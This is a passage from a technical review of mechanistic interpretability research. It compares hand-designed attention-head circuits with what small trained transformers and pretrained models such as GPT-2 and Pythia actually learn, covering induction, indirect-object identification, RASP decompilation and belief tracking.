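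Data can also change the outcome. A model may memorise that one token usually follows another, and in a two-layer model Musat and colleagues found that it learns this before the induction circuit. Memorisation then removes most of the errors that would have taught the model induction. Let $f_r$ be the share of queries about rare tokens, which the model can't memorise, and $f_v$ the share of the remaining queries whose usual answer is wrong in the current text. The gradient for the induction circuit shrinks to approximately

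$$f_r + (1-f_r)\,f_v$$

of its original size. If both shares are 10%, it shrinks to 19%. Repetition has the opposite effect. If the relevant pair appears three times in a long text instead of once, the gradient is about three times as large.

Like the earlier theory, this one assumes orthogonal embeddings and gives each head a fixed, separate subspace to write to. Musat and colleagues prove that weights that start in a small set of interpretable directions stay there during training, but they have only experimental evidence that weights that start elsewhere move towards those directions.

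They also trained deeper models on a two-step lookup, in which the token found by the first lookup becomes the query for the second. They kept only the interpretable directions that mattered for performance. Besides the minimal circuit, the trained heads used a few "aiding" directions that slightly raised accuracy by reducing attention to irrelevant tokens. A diagram with one label per head would omit these directions and look the same as the hand-designed circuit.

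### Selecting one of several lags

A harder task tests whether training also finds a longer design with several heads in one layer. In *Selective Induction Heads*, D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025) generated sequences in which each token depends on the token a fixed number of places back. This number, the lag, is constant within a sequence but varies between sequences. When the lag can be 1, 2 or 3, the model must work it out from the text so far, look back that many places and predict what tends to follow the token it finds. All sequences share one table of transition probabilities, so the model can learn it during training.

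Their hand-designed solution has three layers.

**The first layer gathers evidence.** At position $i$, it compares the current token $s_i$ with the tokens one, two and three places back. The attention score for lag $k$ is the logarithm of the probability that $s_{i-k}$ leads to $s_i$. After softmax, the attention weights are therefore the probabilities themselves, rescaled to add up to one:

$$\tilde p_{i,k} = \frac{P(s_i \mid s_{i-k})}{\sum_{r} P(s_i \mid s_{i-r})},$$

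where the sum runs over the possible lags. If the three probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4, the attention weights are 0.5, 0.17 and 0.33, which favours lag 1. The head also copies the position code of each token it attends to, and this records the weights in the residual stream.

**The second layer collects the evidence from earlier positions, and the design needs several heads to do this.** Position 10 attends to position 8 for lag 2, so it stores that evidence in the coordinate for position 8. Position 9 uses the same coordinate for its evidence about lag 1, so a head that averaged positions 9 and 10 would mix the two. One head therefore reads positions 10, 7 and 4, a second reads 9 and 6, and a third reads 8 and 5. With $K$ consecutive lags, the design uses $K$ heads.

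**The third layer selects the lag.** To predict token 11, it can copy from position 10, 9 or 8. It gives the candidate for lag $k$ a weight proportional to $e^{\beta \bar p_k}$, where $\bar p_k$ is the average evidence for that lag and $\beta$ controls how concentrated the weights are. When $\beta$ is large, nearly all the attention goes to the candidate with the most evidence. The output layer then turns the copied token into a prediction.

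For each lag, the design adds rescaled transition probabilities, whereas the ideal statistical method multiplies the probabilities of all transitions. D'Angelo and colleagues proved that the correct lag has the highest expected score in some cases, such as a choice between two lags, and checked other cases numerically.

D'Angelo and colleagues then trained ordinary attention-only transformers on sequences of 128 tokens, with several sets of lags. The trained models predicted as well as the hand-designed one, while two-layer models failed with every arrangement of heads tested. For lags of 3, 5 and 7, the attention maps of the first and third layers were nearly identical to the designed ones, and the first layer's attention followed the logarithms of the transition probabilities. The second layer's map had a similar diagonal pattern to the designed one but didn't match it. The researchers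 think this is because the heads can divide the earlier positions among themselves in many valid ways.

This is good evidence that trained models use the same three stages, though it comes from accuracy and attention maps rather than from interventions on the heads' outputs. Not all the models can store information the way the design does. The design has a separate coordinate for each of the 128 positions, but a trained model with only a 64-dimensional residual stream performed just as well.

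The differences grow when the second layer has too few heads for the design. With one head and three lags, the design reads only every third position, so it uses about 42 of the 125 informative positions. The trained one-head models made better predictions than this design. D'Angelo and colleagues could not work out how, and called the method "elusive and non-interpretable". In models with five lags and one, two or three second-layer heads, the first and third layers still looked as designed, but the second layer seemed to superpose information in a way the researchers couldn't decode.

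Performance improved with more heads until there were as many heads as lags, so having too few heads did limit the model. The one-head result shows that training can fit more into a head than the designers knew how to, but it can't show whether training would spread the computation over several heads. A trained model that departs from a known design may also match a better one that nobody has written yet. For two lags, the original design uses two heads, but D'Angelo and colleagues later found a different third layer that makes one head sufficient.

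### An unexpected solution to the indirect-object task

GPT-2 small performs the indirect-object task using several groups of heads that pass information along in stages. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) asked what a model would learn if this were its only task. A typical input is a start token, "John", "Mary", "John" and a marker, and the model has to answer "Mary". If the third name is "Mary", the answer is "John". With six names, there are 60 possible sequences.

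A one-layer model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%. If the head treats all names alike, it can't always favor the right one. The marker is the same in every sequence, so the head gives each position a fixed share of its attention. For "Mary" to outscore "John" in the example, its position must get more attention than both positions of "John" together. For "John" to outscore "Mary" when "Mary" is repeated, the first position must get more than the other two together. These conditions can't both be true. Subtracting the names the head reads doesn't help, because names that aren't in the text then score highest.

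Two heads solved the task perfectly in a single layer. Let $c$ be the direction for the correct name and $r$ the direction for the repeated one. The first head attends about equally to the first two names, and its output is closest to $c + r$. The second head's output is closest to $c - r$. The sum is

$$(c + r) + (c - r) = 2c.$$

A person could write a similar circuit, in which one head copies the first two names and the other subtracts the third. The trained heads separate these roles less completely. The second head's output also contains some of $c + r$, and on average only half of its attention goes to the third name.

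Adhikari infers from the attention maps that the second head finds the name that isn't repeated, because the rest of its attention goes mostly to that name. But the head can't detect which name is repeated in a one-layer model, because its score for "John" in the first position doesn't depend on which name comes third. If the first two names stay the same, the ratio of attention between them must therefore stay the same whether "John" or "Mary" is repeated.

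A simpler mechanism could also explain the averaged maps. The head might attend more to some names than to others, and more to the third position. Most of its attention would then go to the later copy of the repeated name when it favors that name, and to the other name when it favors that one. The first copy of the repeated name would get little attention in either case, so the average would look as if the head had detected the repetition.

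A second model, with two layers of one head each, solved the same task differently. Adhikari removed the first layer's output from the second head's queries, keys or values in turn. Accuracy fell by about 100% for queries, 27% for keys and 93% for values, so the second head used the first layer's output mainly through its queries and values. The same task can therefore have two compact solutions, one with two parallel heads and one with two successive heads.

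Adhikari suggests that circuits in large language models may be more complicated because those models have to perform many tasks. The experiment also simplified the language and fixed the template, so it doesn't isolate this cause. Every training batch contained all 60 sequences, so perfect accuracy doesn't show that the circuit would work on new ones.

### Rewriting trained models as programs

All these comparisons start with one design and look for it in the model. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) instead try to recover a program from the weights of an ordinarily trained transformer. This is the reverse of Tracr, which compiles a program into weights.

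The first step rewrites the whole transformer as a program in a variant of RASP, called D-RASP, that uses softmax attention. This is possible because the residual stream is a sum. In the first layer, each vector consists of a token part $t$ and a position part $p$, so a head's attention score splits into four terms:

$$s_{ij} = t_i^\top W_{QK}\, t_j + t_i^\top W_{QK}\, p_j + p_i^\top W_{QK}\, t_j + p_i^\top W_{QK}\, p_j.$$

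Each term becomes one `select` line. The head's output also splits into a token part and a position part, and later layers can combine all the parts that earlier layers produced. This loses no information, but the program grows exponentially with depth. A one-layer model with four heads becomes 56 lines, and a four-layer model with four heads per layer becomes 16,201,616 lines.

Layer normalisation prevents an exact split, because its divisor depends on all the parts together. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a constant can replace the divisor:

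$$\frac{x - \bar x}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\epsilon}}\,\gamma + \beta \;\;\longrightarrow\;\; (x-\bar x)\,\gamma' + \beta.$$

Here $\bar x$ is the average of the vector's entries, $\sigma^2(x)$ is their variance, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $\gamma'$ are learned. The replacement is exact if the variance is the same for every vector. The geometry that Menary and colleagues derived would also keep the divisor nearly constant.

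The second step shortens the program. An automatic procedure attaches an adjustable gate to each connection and trains the gates to remove as many connections as possible while preserving the model's predictions. It then tries to replace the remaining matrices with simple rules such as "key equals query". Huang and colleagues count the program as a success if, on at least 90% of test inputs, its top prediction matches the model's, whether right or wrong, at every position that counted in training.

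They trained GPT-2-style models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task, they tried many architectures and training settings and kept the model that did best on longer inputs. In the table, a model generalises if it was at least 90% accurate on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Tasks with a generalising model | Of these, yielded a short program | Other tasks that yielded one |
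|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 11 | 8 | 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 17 | 14 | 9 | 0 of 3 |

One task was to copy a list in which no token appears twice. The extracted program is the hand-designed induction circuit with extra rules for starting and stopping, and the method found it without being given it as a target. But the model had only one head in each of its two layers, so it could not split either of the circuit's two steps across heads in the same layer.

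Some programs differed from the obvious design. For brackets of one type nested at most four deep, the program attends equally to everything, which gives it the proportions of opening and closing brackets. An elementwise operation then determines which brackets may come next. The program doesn't need the stack-like attention of the designs Wen et al. discuss, because counting is enough when there is only one type of bracket. Models for depths 2 and 12 learned more complicated versions that gave opening and closing brackets different weights.

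Two models learned different algorithms for copying lists in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats. One combined three tokens at a time in an elementwise operation, while the other used only attention.

### What extraction can and cannot establish

The link between generalisation and short programs is strong but not exact. Huang and colleagues trained ten models with different random seeds for each of the eight algorithmic tasks. Of the 80 models, 56 generalised and 56 yielded programs, but the two sets were not identical. For one task, two models yielded programs although none of the ten generalised, and for another, all ten generalised but only seven yielded programs.

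Models trained from different seeds can also implement the same program in different places. Ten models learned to find the most frequent token in a list. After pruning, they had seven different sets of connections among them, but all ten reduced to the same D-RASP program, which doesn't record which layer or head performs each line.

A short program is weaker evidence for a clean implementation than it may seem. The method searches for a small, sufficient set of parts, so it may leave out redundant heads. If two heads count tokens, pruning can remove one without changing which token scores highest, and the program then has only one counting step.

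A failed extraction is also hard to interpret. Five of the formal-language models generalised but didn't yield programs, because replacing layer normalisation with a constant changed their predictions too much. One of the five had one attention head per layer, and three had only one head in the whole network, so in those three at least, the failure can't be due to a computation spread over several heads.

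Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss a short program if the normalisation matters or if an MLP's function doesn't split into separate parts. They consider this uncommon, since most models that generalised could do without the exact normalisation. When they pruned the failed models with the original normalisation in place, most still needed a large share of their connections. Many of these models are therefore probably complicated, but this doesn't show whether the dense connections lie between heads, within single heads or in the MLPs.

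Whether extraction succeeds also depends on the test inputs. Six models were nearly perfect on short inputs but failed on long ones. When Huang and colleagues required agreement only on inputs of up to 50 tokens, three of the six passed the first stage of extraction. The other three still failed, even though their answers on those inputs were almost always correct. Training can therefore produce an accurate solution that this method fails to extract, even within the training range. The result doesn't show whether the computation is spread across heads.

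## When do small transformers share one computation among several heads?

When a circuit is hard to extract from a model, the model might spread its computation over several heads, or it might just be complicated. To tell these apart, researchers need a task for which they can calculate how much each earlier token should contribute to a prediction. Predicting sequences generated by small random processes with hidden states is one such task. Researchers can also run several of these processes side by side, which splits the correct computation into independent parts.

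### One process and one head

In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer transformers on a family of processes named Mess3. Each process is a hidden Markov model that moves at random among three states, which an observer can't see, and emits one of three tokens at every step. It moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$ and otherwise stays where it is. Each state emits its own token with probability $\alpha$, and the remaining probability is split equally between the other two tokens. To predict the next token, a model has to estimate the current state from the tokens so far.

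Old evidence is worth less than new evidence. If the process was in state 1 at some step, the probability that it is in state 1 again $n$ steps later is

$$\tfrac13 + \tfrac23\,\zeta^n, \qquad \zeta = 1 - 3x.$$

The number $\zeta$ is an eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities. Here it is the fraction of the information about the state that remains after each step. If $x$ is 0.15, $\zeta$ is 0.55, so a token three places back counts for about 17% as much as the current one.

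The exact method, Bayes' rule, updates the estimate one token at a time. An attention layer handles all positions in parallel and can only add up contributions, so Piotrowski and colleagues derived an additive version:

$$b_i = \pi + \sum_{j \le i} \zeta^{\,i-j}\,(p_{z_j} - \pi).$$

Here $b_i$ is the estimate at position $i$, $\pi$ gives each state a probability of one third, and $p_{z_j}$ is the estimate from the token at position $j$ alone. A trained model with one head followed this formula closely. Its attention fell with distance as powers of $\zeta$, almost regardless of which tokens the text contained, and its OV circuit wrote in one of three directions, one per token. The MLP layer then transformed the sum into something close to the exact estimate. The formula fitted well for $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.6 and gradually less well outside that range.

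Even here, the attention map alone could be misleading. The second position attended to the first far more strongly than later positions attended to the token just before them. But the vector the head copied from the first position was correspondingly shorter, so the product of attention weight and vector was still correct.

When $x$ is above one third, $\zeta$ is negative and one head is no longer enough. Suppose $x$ is one half, so the process never stays in the same state. If it was in state 1 one step ago, it can't be there now, so a token that suggested state 1 then is evidence against state 1 now. Two steps after the token appeared, it is evidence for state 1 again. The correct weights therefore alternate in sign, which one head can't reproduce because attention weights can't be negative.

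Single-head models did worse on such processes. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the heads in two-head models wrote in opposite directions and that the difference between their weighted attention patterns alternated as the formula requires. In the ideal version, one head reads tokens an even number of places back and the other reads tokens an odd number of places back. Together the heads carry out one step of a single computation, and someone writing the weights by hand would also need two heads for it.

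### Several processes in separate subspaces

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five processes at once. Three were Mess3 processes, and the other two came from a related family with four tokens each. At every step, each process produced a token, and the five together determined a single visible token, one of 432. The data didn't indicate which five tokens a visible token such as 347 stood for. The researchers call each hidden process a factor, and the combination a factored process.

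A model could track the five factors jointly or separately. A joint representation assigns a probability to every combination of states. Each factor has a three-dimensional state, so this takes $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions. A factored representation keeps a separate estimate for each factor, which takes two dimensions each, or 10 in total. It loses no information if the factors evolve independently given the visible tokens.

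The trained models used the factored version. About ten dimensions came to account for 95% of the variance in their activations, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. The factors occupied orthogonal subspaces of the residual stream. A shortage of dimensions can't explain this, because models with 480 dimensions gave similar results. Weight decay can't explain it either, because Shai and colleagues trained the models without it.

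When the training data also included dynamics that no factored representation can capture exactly, the models still learned the factored version early in training, then slowly added dimensions to recover the lost accuracy. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the approach to processes that influence each other. Transformers again kept separate estimates, and replacing one estimate with a counterfactual one steered the model on that factor alone. So the model uses the subspaces that hold these estimates in its computation.

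These results meet half the definition of a clean implementation, since separate factors occupy orthogonal subspaces. They don't show whether each factor also has its own attention heads.

### What the correct computation leaves open

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a 2026 study of transformers trained on factored processes, reports that independent updates can share heads, even when their results go to orthogonal subspaces.

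The reason follows from the additive formula. Let $P_k$ be the projection onto factor $k$'s subspace, and let $v_k(x_j)$ be the vector that encodes what the token at position $j$ reveals about that factor. For every earlier position $j$, the heads together have to supply

$$\sum_h A^h_{ij}\, P_k W^h_{OV}\, x_j = \zeta_k^{\,i-j}\, v_k(x_j).$$

The equation fixes only the sum on the left, not the individual terms. Heads with the same attention pattern can exchange parts of their OV matrices, as in the four-token circuit, but here the attention patterns can also change. For each pair of positions, there is one equation per factor and one attention weight per head. With more heads than factors, many sets of attention maps solve the equations exactly, though each map must be non-negative, add up to at most one over the earlier tokens, and be something a QK circuit can produce. This freedom is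 a likely reason that, as Piotrowski and colleagues noted in a footnote, the details of their match between attention and theory break down when the first layer has many heads.

The study therefore introduces effective subspace attention, a single number for each factor and pair of positions that combines the attention patterns with what the OV circuits deliver to that factor's subspace. In the simplest case, each head multiplies the evidence about factor $k$ by a fixed strength $c^h_k$, which may be negative. One can then write

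$$E^k_{ij} = \sum_h c^h_k\, A^h_{ij},$$

and a correct model has $E^k_{ij} = \zeta_k^{\,i-j}$.

This example has one factor with $\zeta = 0.5$ and two heads, a and b, with strengths 2 and −1. The table shows where the fifth token of a text might attend. Any attention left over goes to a start token, which adds nothing.

| Places back | Attention of head a | Attention of head b | Effective attention, $2a - b$ | Required, $0.5^n$ |
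|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.2375 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

Neither map suggests a smooth decay. Head a attends equally to the tokens one and two places back, and more to the fourth token than to the third. Head b attends most to the token two places back, for no apparent reason. A researcher who plotted the maps would probably call both heads uninterpretable, yet together they carry out the computation exactly. Averaging the maps wouldn't reveal this either, because the result depends on the strengths and their signs.

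The study describes three possible arrangements of trained heads. A head can specialise in one factor, several heads can compose to implement one factor's update (as in the table and in the two-head solution for a negative eigenvalue), or a polysemantic head can contribute to several factors at once. The arrangement depends on the generator's spectrum (the set of eigenvalues of the processes), the number of heads available and the course of training.

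This result shows that heads need not divide along the same lines as the subspaces, but not how often they divide differently in other kinds of data. Its advantage over the toy models of skip-trigrams is that theory specifies the required contributions beforehand, so there is no need to debate afterwards what the heads were supposed to compute.

### How many heads do two processes need?

The influence of the spectrum is easiest to see with two factors. Before running an experiment of this kind, Simplex, Shai's research group, published a prediction about transformers trained on two independent Mess3 processes.

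| Eigenvalues | Predicted number of heads | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 1 | Both factors need the same attention pattern |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 2 | The patterns decay at different rates |
| 0.7 and −0.3 | 3 | One head for the first factor, two for the alternating signs of the second |
| 0.7 and −0.7 | 2 | The factors can share heads |

The top row is the simplest case of a polysemantic head. Such a head can write about each factor in a separate subspace, as the line-width head can with its three jobs. But a single head can't attend in two ways at once, so two different decay rates require a second head.

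The bottom row needs a small repair, because the eigenvalue of a Mess3 process can't fall below −0.5. The same reasoning works with 0.5 and −0.5:

| Places back | Head a | Head b | First factor, $a + b$ | Second factor, $a - b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

The first factor alone would require one head, and the second alone would require two. When they share heads, two are enough for both. Neither head is dedicated to a single factor, and removing either one worsens both predictions.

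Simplex's figure of three heads for 0.7 and −0.3 isn't a strict minimum. Two heads are enough if head a attends in proportion to $0.7^n$ and head b in proportion to $0.7^n + (-0.3)^n$. Both patterns are positive at every distance, and the first factor can be read from head a and the second from $b - a$. Head b's uneven pattern is harder for a QK circuit to produce than a plain decay, so training might still settle on three heads if the model has them. Still, counting the separate parts of a computation reveals little about how many heads it needs. Simplex published a forecast, not a result, but its central idea agrees with the finding that the spectrum helps determine the arrangement.

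The minimum number of heads a set of tasks requires also depends on what follows the attention layer. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (2026) studies what happens when tasks that are each easy for one head followed by a linear classifier have to share a representation. Shlegeris's XOR task needs two heads when a linear classifier follows, but if a neural network follows instead, one head is enough to approximate practically any function, provided it has enough dimensions or numerical precision.

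### Regression with two tasks and one to four heads

Heads also combine with opposite signs in a quite different task, linear regression. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained one-layer attention models to do this task from examples in the input. Each input contains $L$ examples, each pairing a feature vector $x_\ell$ with a number $y_\ell$, followed by a new vector $x_q$. Each $y_\ell$ is a linear function of $x_\ell$ plus noise, and the function changes from one input to the next. The model has to predict the number for $x_q$.

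With two heads, the models learned a positive and a negative head. The positive head attends more to examples that resemble the query, the negative head attends more to those that don't, and the model subtracts one result from the other:

$$\hat y = \mu \sum_\ell \bigl(p^+_\ell - p^-_\ell\bigr)\, y_\ell, \qquad p^{\pm}_\ell \propto e^{\pm\gamma\, x_\ell^\top x_q}.$$

When $\gamma$ is small, $e^{\gamma s}$ is close to $1 + \gamma s$. The constant parts then cancel, which leaves

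$$\hat y \approx \frac{2\mu\gamma}{L} \sum_\ell y_\ell\,(x_\ell - \bar x)^\top x_q,$$

where $\bar x$ is the average feature vector. This is the prediction one would get by fitting a linear model with a single step of gradient descent, after centring the features. One head alone can only take a weighted average of the $y_\ell$, and single-head models had larger errors.

In the experiments with five features, $\gamma$ was about 0.13 and $\mu$ about 3.5. A typical attention score then has a magnitude of about 0.3, so each head gives most examples a roughly equal share of its attention. The useful information is in the small difference between the two heads' attention maps.

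Models with three or four heads learned the same predictor. The strengths of the positive heads added up to about 3.5 and those of the negative heads to about −3.5. He and colleagues' theory determines only these totals. In some runs, heads faded to zero during training, and the number that did varied with the random starting weights.

He et al. then gave the models two tasks at once. Each input had six features, and the models had to predict two numbers, one that depended on features 1 to 4 and another on features 3 to 6.

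| Heads | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 1 | One weighted average for both tasks, with more weight on the shared features 3 and 4 |
| 2 | One positive-negative pair for both tasks, again with slightly more weight on the shared features |
| 3 | A pattern that varied between runs, including a head that was positive for one task and negative for the other |
| 4 | A separate positive-negative pair for each task, which used only that task's features |

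He et al. state that, for $N$ tasks and $H$ heads, each task gets a group of at least two heads when $H \ge 2N$, and tasks share heads when $2 < H < 2N$. They tried only two tasks, so the second range contains only $H = 3$, and the general rule is an extrapolation.

The three-head models are the interesting ones, because they effectively made two separate predictions with one head too few for two pairs. He and colleagues describe the mechanism as complicated and leave a systematic explanation to future work. A simple arrangement shows that it is possible:

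| Head | Attends more to examples that | Contribution to task 1 | Contribution to task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | resemble the query in features 1 to 4 | positive | none |
| b | (attends equally to all) | negative | positive |
| c | differ from the query in features 3 to 6 | none | negative |

Task 1 uses $a - b$ and task 2 uses $b - c$. The equal shares cancel in both, leaving the gradient-descent prediction for the right set of features. Head b provides a baseline for both tasks with opposite signs, like the mixed head that He and colleagues observed. This arrangement is less accurate than two full pairs with the same $\gamma$, because a symmetric pair also cancels the next-largest error in the approximation. Training can therefore improve accuracy by using a fourth head when there is one.

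He et al. call the three-head case superposition. This is debatable under Chan's narrower definition, because there are more heads than tasks. The case fits that definition only if each positive or negative half of a pair counts as a unit, so that four units share three heads. The arrangement in the table suggests that the two tasks never strictly needed four units.

When these models have plenty of heads, they separate the tasks, even though the tasks share two features. He et al. cite earlier work by Chen et al. on tasks with no features in common and exactly as many heads as tasks. In that work, each head learned one task, but only with specially chosen starting weights. So even with separate features and enough heads, we can't tell whether each task will get its own head without knowing something about how training went.

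### From separate subspaces to separate heads

The five factors that Shai and colleagues studied occupy orthogonal subspaces with only 10 dimensions in total, so the OV circuit of one head of ordinary size could write to all five without interference. But that head would have to use the same attention pattern for everything it moves. Factors that need the same pattern can therefore share a head, while factors that need different patterns must use separate heads or combine several shared heads with suitable signs.

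Conversely, two specialised heads could write to overlapping subspaces, as long as later layers can still separate their outputs. So if a model stores two kinds of information orthogonally, that is good evidence that it keeps them separate, but very weak evidence about which heads wrote them.

If several factors share heads, replacing the contents of one factor's subspace should change only the predictions for that factor, while ablating a head should disturb several factors at once. A researcher who only ablated heads would conclude that the model had entangled the factors, even though they occupy separate subspaces. Looking only at the subspaces would lead a researcher to expect a separate head for each factor.

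Effective subspace attention avoids both mistakes, but researchers must know the subspaces in advance to use it. For a factored process, they can derive the subspaces from theory, along with the pattern expected in each. For a language model, they would first have to find the subspaces, and they would have no formula for checking the sum.

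## Do the heads of pretrained language models match the designs?

There is no formula for the correct attention in English text, so researchers who study language models choose a behaviour, look for heads that seem to produce it, and compare those heads with a design. The behaviour with the best evidence for a match is induction.

### Induction heads, from two layers to forty

Elhage and colleagues found the induction circuit in 2021 in a trained two-layer attention-only model, without having predicted it. The hand-designed versions are idealisations of that circuit, so it is unsurprising that small trained models resemble them. It is harder to say whether larger models do too.

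*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports that the QK and OV circuits both work as designed in all the induction heads of those small models. To check for copying, one combines the OV circuit with the embedding and unembedding matrices to get a table of how attending to each token changes the score of every possible next token. In the four-token circuit this table is 10 times the identity matrix, so all its eigenvalues are 10. A trained head's table is messier, but positive eigenvalues are still a sign that tokens tend to raise their own scores.

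This analysis didn't work for models with MLP layers, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour instead. They gave each model a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the earlier copy of the token that should come next (prefix matching) and raises that token's score (copying). Because the tokens are random, a head can't pass this test by relying on ordinary facts about language. They studied 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters, and every model with more than one layer formed induction heads early in training.

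Three heads from the largest model, which has 40 layers, show how much the definition covers.

| What the head does on ordinary text | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats earlier text word for word | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Helps translate between English, French and German | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Matches lines that follow the same template | 0.94 | 0.69 |

On random tokens, all three heads attend as the design requires. But the translation head hardly copies, and Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers have to process its output. The template head can match "January bird" with "April fish" and skip "grey bird", which shares a word with "January bird" but doesn't follow the same pattern. On similar problems, about 65% of its attention goes to the correct positions.

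The behavioural definition also doesn't distinguish between the two induction designs. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of the Q-composition version in GPT-2. They had causal evidence that induction heads drive learning from context in small attention-only models, but rated their evidence for large models as correlational, with some mechanistic support.

More recent work finds the same two stages in a different architecture. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) classified the 192 heads of a model that derives both keys and values from one compressed vector. Previous-token heads appeared in layers 1 to 5, and all five induction heads were in layer 12. The classification used only attention scores on 50 short passages, so it covers where each head attends but not what it outputs. Attention scores alone may not be enough. When *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) searched for the training examples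 that promote induction heads, a probe that measured only prefix matching did worse than one that also took the head's output into account.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) studied heads without choosing a task first, which helps address the worry that their labels could be a product of the tests researchers choose. It averaged each head's attention between pairs of token types over a corpus, then ranked heads by how far they depart from that average in particular texts. Heads that earlier work had linked to learning from context clustered at the top of the ranking, along with heads that track position or content. In three Pythia models, replacing every head with its average behaviour left the loss unchanged early in training, but the losses of the original and altered models diverged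 around the time induction began. The heads with familiar labels therefore stand out on ordinary text, though this measure doesn't show that each has only one function.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small does the indirect-object task, which takes more steps than the two needed for induction. When the text mentions Mary once and John twice, the correct answer is "Mary". GPT-2 small gives the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The researchers worked backwards from the output with path patching and found a circuit of 26 heads in seven roles. The first three rows of the table count only the main heads, so the numbers don't add up to 26.

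| Role | Heads | Function in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Mark the token after the first "John" |
| Induction | 2 | Attend from the second "John" to that marked token |
| Duplicate-token | 2 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Tell the name movers which name to avoid |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" from the last position and copy it |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the scores of the names they attend to |
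| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

A person could write this algorithm as a program that finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other. The name movers fit their part of it well, giving "Mary" 59% of their attention on average. When Wang and colleagues passed names through each name mover's OV circuit, the same name was among the top five predictions over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

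The circuit also explains why the model fails more often when another sentence repeats Mary's name. Both names are then duplicates, and the model wrongly ranks "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% otherwise. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

The induction heads match the design only in part. On repeated random tokens, they match prefixes and copy as expected. In the indirect-object task, however, the model uses their output as a pointer to the position of the first "John". When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the induction and duplicate-token heads with output from sentences in which that position was different, the damage was at least 88% as large as from disrupting the S-inhibition heads directly. With output from sentences that had another name in the same position, it was less than 8% as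 large. The QK half of the induction design therefore matches what the heads do in this task, but their copying contributes little to it.

The backup heads are the clearest departure from one head per step. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the gap between the two names' scores fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They suspected that this was due to dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of the network and so favors models that can cope with missing parts.

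They also note that heads may look redundant only because the test covers a small part of what the model does. The backup heads' behaviour before the removal fits this idea. Four of the eight resembled name movers, two copied both names equally, one favoured the first mention of the repeated name, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. These heads may do different things on other text and happen to overlap on these sentences. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) also links backup behaviour to heads that suppress copying. If a head suppresses a name only after earlier heads have promoted it, removing the earlier heads also removes the suppression, which makes up for part of the loss.

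The circuit was still incomplete after the backup heads were added. Its 26 heads alone reproduce 87% of the score gap. As a stricter test, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then checked whether the two still agreed. The two agreed when the removed heads were random or all had the same role. But a search for the worst cases found sets of heads, usually with several roles, whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by up to 87% of the original gap. Some of the computation therefore takes place outside the circuit, in places the role labels don't predict.

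Similar roles appear in other models. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) removed heads one at a time from models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters and picked the head in each model that most suppressed the repeated name. All three heads attended strongly to the second mention of that name, with average attention of 0.93, 0.34 and 0.53, and all three lowered the name's score. Picking only the strongest head can't show whether other heads share the role. Compensation also appears outside GPT-2. In Pythia-160M, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* observed some heads' induction scores fall while others' rose, whereas in the much smaller Pythia-14M the changes mostly went in one direction.

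### Do the same heads appear on different inputs?

If a head implements one step of an algorithm, it should appear in the circuit whichever tokens the algorithm processes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) tested this on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each text contained five random words, a target word and ten distractors, then the first five words again, and the model had to produce the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands in the training data, or from a mixture of all four. The researchers ran ACDC three times for each model in each of these five conditions, which gave 75 circuits.

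The induction heads were almost always the same across the five conditions. In Pythia-1B, all heads labelled as induction heads belonged to the core, the set of connections that ACDC selected in every condition, and in Pythia-410M seven of eight did. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads that attended from the last position to the answer were in the core. In every model above 70 million parameters, such heads were also more strongly connected to earlier previous-token heads, through K-composition, than other heads in the same layers were. This is direct evidence from the weights that models with MLP layers use the design's link between the two kinds of head.

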